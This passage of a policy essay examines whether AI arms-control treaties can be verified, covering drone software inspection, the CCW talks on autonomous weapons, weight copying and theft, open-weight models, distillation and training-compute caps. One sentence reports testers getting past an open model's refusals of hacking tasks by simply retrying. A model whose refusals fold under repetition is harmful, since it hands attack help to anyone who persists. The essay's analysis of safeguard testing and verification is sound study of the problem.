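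He also considers obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but nobody can read it. Inspectors could keep the scrambled program and compare it with the one they find later. But he says DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, estimated that experts could crack the best existing techniques with about a day's work. Hashing looks clearly better for this purpose.

His other main idea uses Van Eck radiation, the faint electromagnetic emissions that electronics give off as they process code. These emissions are too garbled to show which algorithms a complicated drone is running. But a sensor attached to the drone could, without access to the code, learn the patterns that the approved software normally produces and raise an alarm when it picked up an unfamiliar one.

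Something similar has worked in experiments. In DARPA-funded work that Mittelsteadt cites, Haider Khan and colleagues used electromagnetic signals to detect malicious software in electronic devices, and succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. Mittelsteadt infers that the same process could detect treaty violations beyond reasonable doubt. That inference seems too strong, for several reasons.

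- Malware typically makes a device carry out instructions that it did not carry out before. A state could change an AI model by replacing its weights, in which case the drone might perform the same sequence of operations on different numbers. The emissions might then change very little. Mittelsteadt himself says that researchers need to study how well the method works for machine learning.
- A company that looks for malware wants to find it. Under a treaty, the drone's owner is the suspect, and could spend years designing a change that the sensor would not notice.
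- A military drone also works in difficult conditions. Mittelsteadt notes that ageing circuits, power lines and radar jammers can all affect the readings.
- The 99 per cent figure is a detection rate, and does not reveal how often the sensor would raise a false alarm. If inspectors checked 1,000 drones a day with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, they would get about ten alarms a day even if nobody cheated.

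Mittelsteadt's more modest claim is easier to accept. An uncertain alarm can still be useful if it leads to another inspection.

Both hashing and emission monitoring detect changes, whether or not they break the rule. Militaries update their software for many legitimate reasons, so monitoring a whole drone could produce constant requests for inspection. It would make more sense to keep the weapon-release code short, put it on a separate processor and agree to change it rarely. Inspectors could then ignore updates to navigation or communications and examine any change to the weapon-release code. This combination of a small verification zone and a fingerprint is probably the most promising of Mittelsteadt's ideas.

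It would still cover only the drones that inspectors had seen. It also could not stop a state from openly abandoning the agreement on the first day of a war, removing the devices and loading any software it liked. The other side would know that something had changed but might have very little time to respond.

### Limiting what outsiders can see

Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states could limit physical features instead of software, choosing ones that are easy to observe and hard to change, such as size, weight, endurance or the kind of warhead. For example, states could ban all small armed drones, including those that a person steers, and no software update could get around the ban.

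Cold War negotiators did much the same when they limited missiles instead of warheads. They gave up some conventional missiles they didn't particularly object to in exchange for a rule they could verify.

For small drones, states would seem to give up a lot in this exchange, because the ban would cover useful remotely piloted drones along with autonomous ones. Scharre and Lamberth themselves say that military value is the most important factor in whether states will accept a ban. Whether a drone is armed is also easier to change than its size. A soldier can attach a grenade to an unarmed drone in the field, so a state could keep a large fleet of permitted drones and weapons to fit to them. The approach seems more promising for larger systems, where adding a weapon requires visible changes and each vehicle is easier to count.

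The other option is to regulate behaviour. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of rules for how autonomous naval vessels should act near other ships, or how armed systems should signal that they are about to escalate. Each navy could write its own software, since the rules would cover only what its vessels did, and other navies could check compliance by watching them.

Scharre and Lamberth object that a software update can change behaviour too, but this objection is weaker here than it is for inspections. If new software makes a vessel sail dangerously close to a foreign ship, that ship's crew will notice. Rivals cannot predict the violation, but they can see it and respond. That may be enough for a peacetime rule where a single violation does limited harm, but not for a rule meant to prevent a surprise attack, because the first visible violation could be the attack. The approach also doesn't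 work where there is no outward behaviour to watch, as in Scharre and Lamberth's example of the role of AI in nuclear command and control.

### Where rules on autonomous weapons stand

Governments have meanwhile been negotiating rules on the use of autonomous weapons without settling how to verify compliance. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work out what an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons might contain, and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

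An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows the kind of agreement the expert group's members had in mind. It describes lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. It would prohibit the use of any that cannot comply with the laws of war, and would require enough human judgement and control to ensure compliance. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out on its own. They should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.

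The draft says a state should review whether a weapon is still lawful after any change, including a software update, that significantly affects how it chooses or attacks targets. The state would conduct that review itself, as it would the original legal review and any investigation of a suspected violation. The draft encourages governments to share their review practices voluntarily, but gives no other country or international body a right to inspect anything. It would require states to destroy some weapons, but not to let outsiders confirm that they had done so.

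The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the final report a week after its adoption. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he listed its main subjects as the description of the weapons, the application of the laws of war, human judgement and control, ways to reduce risks, and responsibility for violations. He did not mention verification. At the same meeting, Russia said that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the removal of important paragraphs, and said the level of ambition was well below its expectations.

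A United Nations transcript of the September session, part of the final negotiations, shows that the chair explained the description of an autonomous weapon as depending on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. A state therefore could not exempt a drone by claiming that it was built for remote control and had an autonomous mode only as a backup. But the category then depends on a property that outsiders find especially hard to observe. The chair's explanation also does not settle whether a drone counts as capable if it lacks only a software update.

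Türkiye put a reservation on record at the same session, stating that the report should not be read as requiring states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. Mittelsteadt's verification zones would require some access to code, so states could raise this objection even to his limited inspections.

In November 2026 the treaty's members met in Geneva. The talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference chair, Julien Thöni, said countries had agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Campaigners saw the agreement as another delay. Around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, which the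 United States, Russia and Israel opposed, and the agreement did not settle whether the rules would be binding, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

In these accounts, the dispute was over whether the rules should be binding, and checking compliance does not come up. They therefore do not show that governments had accepted the skeptics' argument that verification is impossible. Scharre and Lamberth list the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons among the agreements that have no formal verification system, so new rules without inspections would follow the convention's usual practice. Governments that resist binding rules also have reasons unrelated to verification, including wanting to keep developing the weapons.

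The drafters could still add inspections before 2028, but the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them could block the change. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of human control, and Türkiye opposes basing a binding treaty on the expert group's work.

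## Does easy copying make limits impossible to check?

A software update can give one machine a new ability, and copying can spread that ability to any number of machines in any number of countries. In 2021 NSCAI, the US commission that called arms control of AI weapons unverifiable, referred to the "inherently transmissible nature of AI algorithms". Thomas Reinhold, who rejected the pessimists' conclusion, acknowledged in 2022 that software can be "seamlessly copied, cloned, and distributed". If a state can copy a forbidden program overnight and hide it on a disk, it is hard to see what an inspector could check.

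NSCAI made a slightly different argument, about how to stop AI weapons from spreading, and dealt with verification in a separate recommendation. The commissioners worried that terrorists might build weapons from commercial parts, and wanted governments to counter this with shared intelligence and ordinary policing. For more sophisticated weapons, they wanted designs that unauthorised users could not operate or reprogram. Easy copying makes it harder to stop software from spreading, but how much it hinders verification depends on what states have promised.

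### Moving a model and moving uranium

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits. A network link that carries 10 gigabits a second can move it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Amazon published the weights of a model about this size on 1 December 2026. The model is called Ergo and is labelled as having 1.1 trillion weights. A smuggler could also carry the file on a drive, without using a network. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions a two-terabyte drive that costs $90.

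The important difference between stealing uranium and copying a model is what remains afterwards, not weight, since a person could also carry 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Stealing uranium reduces the plant's stock. Nuclear inspectors rely on this when they check that what came in, minus what went out, matches what is in the store. When someone copies a model, the original stays in place, so no account shows a loss. The new owner can then make more copies for almost nothing, whereas a state that has stolen 25 kilograms of uranium and wants 50 needs another theft or an enrichment plant.

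*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research by Nevo and colleagues suggesting that unauthorised copying may be somewhat easier to detect when a model reaches terabytes in size. For example, if a company limited its data centre's outgoing traffic to a megabyte a second, a thief using the entire allowance would need nearly twelve days to remove one terabyte, which would give the company a chance to notice. This helps an honest owner catch a thief, but under a treaty the owner may be the one cheating, and could lift the limit or copy the model onto a drive.

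### Counting, spread and destruction

Missile inspectors compare the number of weapons at a base with the number declared. Counting copies of a targeting model would be pointless, since an army that declared forty could have four hundred within hours. The count would also be a poor measure of the army's strength, because one file can supply every drone in a fleet. Inspectors therefore lose little by counting the drones or the chips instead.

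Easy copying is a bigger problem for stopping a model from spreading than for checking limits. Scharre told CyberScoop that it takes only one person to leak a model. Anyone with the model's weights and suitable chips can then run it, whereas someone with a missile design still has to build the missile. The parties to a treaty could still check on each other after a leak, but they might see less point in keeping a limit that outsiders could ignore.

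Confirming that a model has been destroyed is harder still. Inspectors can watch workers cut up a missile and know it is gone, but if they watch an engineer erase a model, the owner still has to convince them that no other copy exists. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem with undeclared sites in Iraq, but they at least had physical clues, such as an oversized electricity supply. A switched-off drive in a safe uses no power and emits nothing detectable from outside. A whistleblower might reveal it, but very few people need to know it is there. A treaty requiring proof that no copy survives would be close to impossible to verify.

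### Holding a model and producing a better one

These problems mainly affect rules on possession, under which a state promises not to hold a certain model. They matter less for rules on development, because copying a model doesn't make it more capable. To get a better model, somebody has to train it, and that takes chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need at least 46 days for that, though better algorithms are reducing the amount of compute needed.

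Running a model takes chips too. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just storing the weights of a trillion-weight model takes thirteen of them. One running copy can handle many requests at once, but a state that wanted to use the model across its economy or its armed forces would still need thousands of chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues therefore propose to verify both development and deployment by accounting for chips. They reject accounting for data or algorithms partly because these take up little physical space.

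This approach mostly misses small-scale use. Baker and colleagues cover only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and they concede that a frontier model may be dangerous at a smaller scale. Hidden sites could also be fairly large. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At sixteen chips per copy, a site just below that size could run about 600 copies of the trillion-weight model. That would be too few to support a national economy but might be plenty for a campaign of cyberattacks.

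Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could address copying more directly by encrypting the weights so that only chips with special security features could decrypt them. Anyone could still copy the file, but the copy would be useless on other chips. However, they expect that states could get around these features until researchers make substantial progress on securing them. Encryption also comes too late for any model whose weights are already public.

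### Stored and stolen weights

If states banned a dangerous model that one of them had already trained, that state could stop running it, keep the file and wait. To break the ban, it would load the weights onto chips it already used for permitted work, probably within hours. Turning plutonium metal into weapon components takes at least a week, so in how quickly it could be used, a stored model is closer to a finished bomb than to a stock of metal. Inspectors in the data centre might notice the change, or the state might expel them first, but either way other states would have little warning.

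States could verify a limit on a dangerous ability much more easily if they agreed on it before anyone had built a model with that ability. A cheat would then have to start with a training run, which the other side would have weeks or months to detect.

Theft removes this advantage, because a state that steals a rival's weights skips the training run that inspectors are looking for. Copying alone does not produce a better model, but the state can continue training the stolen one, which usually takes far less compute than starting from scratch.

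The main remedy is to prevent theft of the weights. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to monitor every copy of a deployed model, since inspectors would have to know everywhere it runs. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and then watching that data centre closely. This seems sensible, because inspectors have long experience of guarding buildings and much less of tracking files, but a single successful theft defeats it. Scher and Thiergart include protection against theft among the work that has to start early.

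### Openly released models

Many developers publish their weights on purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) accepts that this has benefits, such as letting researchers study a model directly. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains that a developer can never withdraw a published model. Users can also remove its safeguards and run it where nobody is monitoring them. The safeguards may not be strong to begin with. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times. A treaty could require developers to add safeguards, but nobody could verify that users had kept them.

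How much this matters depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap in general ability at three months in October 2025, and in May 2026 put it at four months for the period since January. Raschka found that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

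The gap looks wider in hacking. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October 2026 Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, gives a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers cannot train on their questions. All of these figures may understate the top companies' lead because, as Raschka notes, those companies may reach a given score earlier with unreleased models.

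Within about three to ten months of a closed model's release, anyone can download a model roughly as capable. This is a serious problem for a rule on possession, since a government would be promising to give up something its own citizens could soon get for free.

It is much weaker evidence against a development rule. The companies that make Kimi and the other leading open models trained their own weights, using large numbers of chips, rather than copying a rival's. The gap therefore mostly reflects how quickly competitors can build a similar model. If their governments joined a treaty that capped training, the cap would apply to these companies too.

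### What recent proposals do about existing models

Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to prevent the development of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty that would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. People could keep using existing models. A recall would be very hard, if not impossible, to enforce because anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which were trained with four or five times as many operations as the cap allows.

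Inspectors would start by checking whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be kept in a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues thus concede most of the copying argument about possession. They can do so because they mainly fear future models. The draft would do much less for someone worried about a model that already exists. Sixteen H100s, which could run without any monitoring, have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, just enough to run a trillion-weight model.

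Developers can also copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. They don't need to see the teacher's weights, so locking the weights in a data centre doesn't prevent it. A company can look for customers who request suspiciously large amounts of output, but it can't monitor requests to an open model that others run on their own computers.

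A rough calculation shows how small such a project could be. Suppose a developer takes an open model with 30 billion weights and trains it on 10 billion tokens (short pieces of text) written by a teacher model.

- Training takes about six operations per weight per token, or 1.8 × 10^21 in total.
- Generating the text takes about two operations per token for each weight that the teacher uses. If it uses 50 billion of its weights at a time, as many large models do not use all of theirs for each token, the total is 10^21.

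The whole project needs about 2.8 × 10^21 operations, well below the 10^22 at which monitoring would begin. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would finish in about five days, but generating text is often less efficient, so a week or two may be more realistic. A treaty could also count the student's original training towards the limit, but inspectors would still have to find out that somebody had done the extra work on an unmonitored cluster.

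Distillation mainly spreads abilities that somebody has already developed. A small student model usually falls short of its teacher, and a state that wanted to move well beyond the best existing model would probably still need a large training run. But distillation weakens the link between how much compute a developer uses and how capable its model is, which makes any fixed compute threshold less reliable.

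Baker and colleagues think verification could be used to oversee the most advanced models, so that governments understand new abilities and use them for defence before they spread. They do not expect it to hold back a particular ability indefinitely. AISI similarly describes the gap between closed and open models as time for people who defend computer networks to prepare, currently four to seven months on its figures. Limits on new training could give them longer to prepare for abilities that no model has yet, but not for those already in a published model.

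## Can military AI be told apart from civilian AI?

A treaty that restricts only military AI must define what counts as military, and inspectors must then be able to recognise it. A treaty could succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the other, although writers on arms control often cover both by calling AI dual-use. For example, negotiators might agree on a clear definition of a military targeting program, but inspectors might still be unable to tell one from a program that sorts holiday photographs.

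### What a ban would cover

Scharre and Lamberth think arms control usually needs a "focal point", a line so simple that each side can expect the other to recognise it. "No gas" was such a line, but "no AI" would not be, because AI has no agreed definition and many military uses of it have little to do with weapons. Software that predicts when a truck engine will fail, for example, also makes an army more effective. They compare a ban on AI to a hypothetical nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialisation". It is unclear whether such a pledge would have stopped civilian trains from carrying soldiers, or closed every factory that could make a rifle.

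States never tried to ban industry, but they did negotiate over particular industrial products, including submarines, aircraft, poison gas and exploding bullets. Some of those rules failed, but Scharre and Lamberth argue that definitions were not to blame. Everyone knew what a submarine was, and limits on bombing could work without anyone giving up civilian aircraft. The rules failed because the distinction between permitted and forbidden targets collapsed in wartime. Scharre and Lamberth add that outright bans might have done better. That is hard to believe of military aircraft, given how useful they were and how much weight Scharre and Lamberth themselves put on military value. Even so, they are right that a general-purpose technology can have applications that are easy to name.

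A rule on AI need not mention AI. "A person must order every shot" applies to a drone whether it runs a neural network or a conventional program. A cap on training limits the number of operations, whatever the finished model is for. Negotiators would still have to define what counts as an order, or where one training run ends and the next begins, and such definitions can grow long. The treaties on land mines and cluster munitions read like total bans, but Scharre and Lamberth point out that their definitions contain complicated exceptions.

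They doubt that rules based on technical specifications would work for a technology that is still changing, because the drafters would probably fail to foresee the details. They expect rules about a weapon's intended purpose to work better, such as the ban on lasers meant to blind people permanently. Such rules are harder to verify, because an inspector can measure a laser's power but not its designer's intention.

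So the definitional argument is a good one against a ban on "military AI" and a fairly weak one against narrower rules.

### The same model on both sides of the line

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls AI research "completely inseparable" between civilian and military applications and concludes that nobody could restrict one while permitting the other. It contrasts AI with nuclear technology, where power stations use low-enriched uranium and bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The contrast is real but overstated, because the same centrifuges can produce both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, and inspectors have to go inside the plant and take a sample to tell which it is producing.

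"Inseparable" also treats AI as a single thing. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, looked at foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Hickey, who was at OpenAI, rated how easily an outsider could tell civilian from military work at each stage:

- very low for algorithms
- low for training data
- low to medium for compute
- medium for the software built around a model
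- high for the hardware that the model finally controls

The low ratings reflect how easily a civilian model can be put to military use. A model that helps doctors make diagnoses could help medics sort casualties on a battlefield, and one that answers customers' questions could analyse intelligence reports. Converting a model takes extra training, called fine-tuning, which needs far less data than the original training and so costs much less. However, an inspector can learn more from the fine-tuning data than from the original training data. Satellite images of missile launchers suggest a military purpose, which would be hard to infer from a copy of much of the internet.

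Hickey thinks militaries' needs give some guidance on whether compute is for military use. Durability and security often matter more than speed inside a weapon, so armed forces will probably use older types of chip in weapons. A state that buys thousands of the newest chips is therefore unlikely to want them for its missiles. But it might want them for weapons research or for processing surveillance data, and an observer would have to know a lot about the buyer to tell.

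These ratings are one author's judgments, but the pattern is plausible. "Inseparable" describes an algorithm well but an anti-ship missile poorly. Verification is difficult because the differences between military and civilian AI appear late. By the time a model is steering a recognisable weapon, the state has finished most of the work that a rival would have wanted to know about.

### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

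*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives the most systematic account of the problem. Vaynman and Volpe observe that every modern arms control agreement has limited something with at least some civilian use. Long-range rockets also launch satellites, and the chemical industry makes fertiliser as well as poisons. Dual use alone therefore cannot rule out an agreement. They use two properties to explain why it causes so much more trouble for some technologies than for others.

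They call the first distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. They judge it by what the technology looks like, whether the military and civilian versions come from the same development and production process, whether armed forces deploy it in recognisable patterns, and how quickly a state could convert one version into the other. If distinguishability is low, a state needs more information before it can trust that a rival is complying.

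The second property is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. It is judged by the range of uses and how cheaply people can add new ones. If integration is high, an inspector who comes to check one thing will probably see others that the treaty does not cover. When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, states want more inspection, but high integration makes them less willing to accept it.

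Combining the two properties gives four possibilities.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles to agreement. Example: long-range missiles since about 1970 | States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections. Example: combat aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart | States need intrusive inspections but can usually tolerate them. Example: nuclear technology | The "dead zone": states need inspections that they cannot tolerate. Example: drones since about 2006 |

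Long-range missiles were at first hard to tell apart from space rockets. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on the missiles in 1964, both countries launched missiles and spacecraft from similar above-ground pads, and the Soviet missile and space programmes shared boosters. The Americans asked to inspect civilian as well as military sites, and the Soviets refused. Over the following years both countries moved their missiles into hardened underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed on well-known launch pads. By 1971 American intelligence could easily tell the two programmes apart, and in the arms talks of the 1970s the United States stopped demanding inspections. Vaynman and Volpe argue that better satellites do not explain the change, because American analysts were describing real differences between the rockets.

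Military and civilian nuclear technology never became easy to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses, so an inspector in a uranium plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors might steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but they raised no concern about military secrets outside the nuclear field.

By contrast, an observer can tell a fighter from an airliner, but air forces use fighters for many missions and keep them near other equipment. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped combat aircraft and allowed inspections, but limited when and where inspectors could visit.

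Early drones were fairly easy to recognise as military, but commercial competition later made small drones cheap and useful in many industries. Many military drones now look the same as civilian ones, and an inspector at a drone factory could learn a good deal about products that no treaty restricts. States have not agreed to limit drones.

Technologies can also move into the dead zone. Early satellites did only a few jobs, and American analysts were good at working out what Soviet ones were for. By the late 1970s, satellites supported ordinary military forces as well as commercial services, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the first round, the Soviets repeatedly asked to count the Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Americans insisted it was not one but struggled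 to find a way for the Soviets to verify this.

### How strong is the evidence?

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies, which made 29 cases because some changed category over time. In two cases, military and civilian versions were easy to tell apart and the technology had few uses. The superpowers reached agreements on both. Sixteen were easy to tell apart but widely used. States limited many of these, eight of them without cooperative monitoring. Six were hard to tell apart but had few uses, and three of these were covered by agreements (nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons). The five cases in the dead zone, where technologies are hard to tell apart and widely used, were cyber weapons, motor vehicles, and the later periods of drones, biotechnology and space technology. The only agreement among those five was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification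 problems.

The pattern fits the theory well, but five cases are few, and factors other than verification may explain some of them, as political disputes partly do for cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe used written criteria for their ratings, but they already knew how each case had turned out. The Biological Weapons Convention also suggests that states in the dead zone can sometimes agree on a rule without a reliable way to check it.

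AI is not one of the 24 technologies Vaynman and Volpe studied. They left out anything that cannot be a weapon or carry one, such as electricity and microprocessors. They reasoned that states have had little to gain from limiting such things, so counting them would have made the theory look better supported than it is. AI resembles the technologies they left out more than those they included, so what they say about AI in their conclusion is an extrapolation.

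Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges", because military AI will look like civilian AI, the signs of its purpose will be deep in the code, and AI will be used throughout both armed forces and economies. They expect states to refuse to reveal algorithms that might expose other information. They suggest regulating behaviour instead, but accept that states could then respond only after the damage is done.

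Vaynman and Volpe make a strong argument about controls on military applications of AI, but they assume that inspectors must separate those applications from civilian ones. They do not consider a rule that would limit both in the same way.

### Can governments make military AI recognisable?

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe still put AI in the dead zone, and they think it may move other weapons into it. A warship without a crew needs no living quarters, so it could look more like a cargo vessel. But they are more hopeful than before that governments could make military AI recognisable, much as they made missiles recognisable by choosing where to put them.

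Vaynman and Volpe suggest that military systems could carry a cryptographic watermark, use special chips, or run on isolated networks. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set these standards and require other countries to adopt them in return for advanced military AI. Their conditions are that cheating must not bring a large or lasting advantage and that the rules must not expose the companies' secrets.

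The watermark seems unlikely to work against a state determined to cheat. It would show that a marked system is military, but inspectors mainly need to know that an unmarked system is not military. A cheating state would leave the mark off, which would not hurt it unless someone found out. Missile silos were different because the superpowers had their own reason to build them. A missile in a hardened silo was more likely to survive an attack, so hiding missiles among civilian rockets would have made them more vulnerable.

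Isolated networks are a better idea because armed forces already want to protect their secrets. If they kept all serious military AI on separate machines, rivals would at least know which buildings housed it. But *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes militaries relying more and more on public cloud services and foundation models. It recommends that research institutions separate civilian from military staff, models, computers and funding. Armed forces might resist this because commercial models are often better than anything they could build themselves.

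Rivals may not always need to check civilian computers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns security devices attached to AI chips, suggests that in many cases states may trust their intelligence agencies to find the important military sites. For dangers that do not depend on such a site, the devices might stop ordinary chips from training on certain data, such as risky biological data. Because this restriction would depend on the data rather than the user, it would apply equally to civilian and military laboratories. The paper also raises what it calls a more speculative possibility, a chip that locks itself when it detects that it is operating a military drone.

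### Limiting civilian and military training together

A cap on all large training runs would cover civilian and military AI alike, so inspectors would have to establish how much computation a run used, but not whether the customer was a hospital or an army. Scher and Thiergart would rather states restricted dangerous development and deployment, but they say people don't understand the dangers well enough to write such a rule. They call a limit on large runs imprecise but potentially easier to agree on and enforce, even between states that distrust each other. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit what models can do, and describe compute as an "available proxy".

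When Cold War negotiators accepted similar imprecision, armies had to give up some conventional missiles. A training cap would mainly affect companies and the people who might have used their next models. Drug researchers would go without a better model, as would militaries, and the treaty could not exempt the researchers without distinguishing civilian from military AI, which the cap was meant to avoid. If civilian projects were exempt, militaries would have a strong reason to label their own projects civilian.

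How much the civilian economy would lose depends heavily on the level of a compute cap, and governments would argue mostly about that level. In their review of proposed agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten list caps from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach the lowest cap in about 28 hours and the highest in a little over three years. The lowest cap would have prevented DeepSeek-R1, while the highest would have allowed a model trained with roughly 250 times as much compute as R1.

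Industries have accepted burdensome treaties before. In their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe point out that American chemical companies had reason to join the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection system, because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. But those companies could still sell most of their products. A strict training cap would prevent AI companies from making the product they are competing to build, so the precedent is better evidence that AI companies would tolerate inspectors than that they would tolerate a cap.

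A less restrictive option is to require notice of large training runs without forbidding them. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China each declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. This also treats civilian and military work alike, and companies could continue training. It would warn each side of what the other was doing but would not slow either down. Daley adds that a country expecting a decisive lead would have little reason to give its rival that warning.

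These rules would do little to limit ordinary military AI. Baker and colleagues note that their methods for checking large-scale work would not necessarily cover small models, which typically serve narrow purposes. A program that recognises tanks from the air could easily be one of them. A government worried mainly about autonomous weapons would be asking its companies for a large sacrifice for the sake of a rule that did little to limit those weapons. The cap makes much more sense for a government worried about the most capable general models, whoever owns them.

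### Where the two kinds of rule fall

Vaynman and Volpe did not sort AI rules into use rules and development rules, so the placements that follow extend their theory. The placements also broaden the idea of distinguishability, which Vaynman and Volpe apply to the difference between civilian and military activity. An inspector needs a visible difference between whatever a treaty allows and whatever it forbids.

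To verify a rule that a person must order every shot, inspectors would have to tell a drone that obeys the rule from one that does not, and the two can look identical. Comparison with civilian drones is unnecessary because an armed military drone is plainly military. The software that controls its weapons also connects to navigation, communications and other systems that armies want to keep secret. As militaries build drones today, the rule is therefore in the dead zone, where checking requires access that states are unwilling to grant. If the weapon had its own small processor, inspectors could examine that and leave the rest closed. The rule would then be closer to the position of nuclear technology, where checking requires access that states can accept.

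A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons fits the theory less well. Launch systems are few and specialised, which should make inspection tolerable, but no nuclear power is likely to show a rival how its launch controls work. Integration covers what inspectors might learn beyond the subject of a treaty, but here the launch controls are both the subject and the secret. Nuclear safeguards largely avoid this problem because most inspections take place in states that have promised not to own nuclear weapons.

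*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives the most optimistic placement for a development rule. It applies the theory to superintelligence, AI that would far surpass human abilities. The paper accepts that states are unlikely to control AI in general, but argues that a superintelligence project would stand out from most civilian work because it would need the very largest data centres. It also argues that superintelligence cannot be integrated into an economy before it exists. For these reasons, it places the rule in the easiest category, with missiles. It concedes in a footnote that this could change if developers learn to spread training across many sites or use much less compute.

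This seems too optimistic even without those changes. The data centres and companies that would produce superintelligence are already part of the economy, though superintelligence itself may not be yet. Until quite late, a project to build it might also look like work on the next commercial model. Daley is more cautious and places the computing clusters behind the most advanced AI between missile silos and biotechnology. Their size and power use make these clusters visible, but a single one may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes. An outside observer could therefore find a cluster and still not know whether its chips are training a forbidden model.

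Military and civilian training runs are therefore hard to tell apart, and the prospects for a training cap depend on how closely the two are integrated. If companies train their largest models on the same clusters that do secret government work, the cap is close to the dead zone. If they keep large training runs in separate facilities, as *The Manhattan Trap* recommends, it is closer to nuclear technology. In their chapter, Vaynman and Volpe reject an "IAEA for AI" because inspectors would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the model. Inspectors might well need all that to work out what a model is for, but to enforce a cap they need to know only how much computation went into training it. That is a much smaller request, provided that they can measure the computation without seeing the rest.

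*The Manhattan Trap* would leave autonomous drones, automated cyberattacks and AI that can design biological weapons to separate agreements. Those agreements would be hard to negotiate because drones, cyber weapons and biotechnology are three of the five cases that Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone.

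## Does AI development have an equivalent of fissile material?

To enforce a cap on training, inspectors need something they can measure, as nuclear inspectors measure plutonium and enriched uranium. Skeptics of AI treaties often objected that AI has no comparable ingredient. Mittelsteadt, explaining why so many people dismissed inspections of AI systems, wrote that AI algorithms leave no obvious visible trace when they run and that there is no standard set of inputs that "create AI". Each system combines sensors, communications links, semiconductors and other parts in its own way. Outsiders therefore struggle to detect AI being used or made.

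Mittelsteadt was writing about machines such as drones, and his remark is true of them. A program that recognises vehicles may need only modest hardware, and an army can run it on many kinds of processor. The remark is much less true of the largest general models, whose developers all need thousands of AI chips working together for weeks or months. The question is whether AI inspectors could rely on those chips as nuclear inspectors rely on uranium.

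### Why nuclear inspectors follow the material

Fissile material is useful to inspectors because every nuclear weapon requires it, and it is scarce, hard to make, and detectable with instruments.

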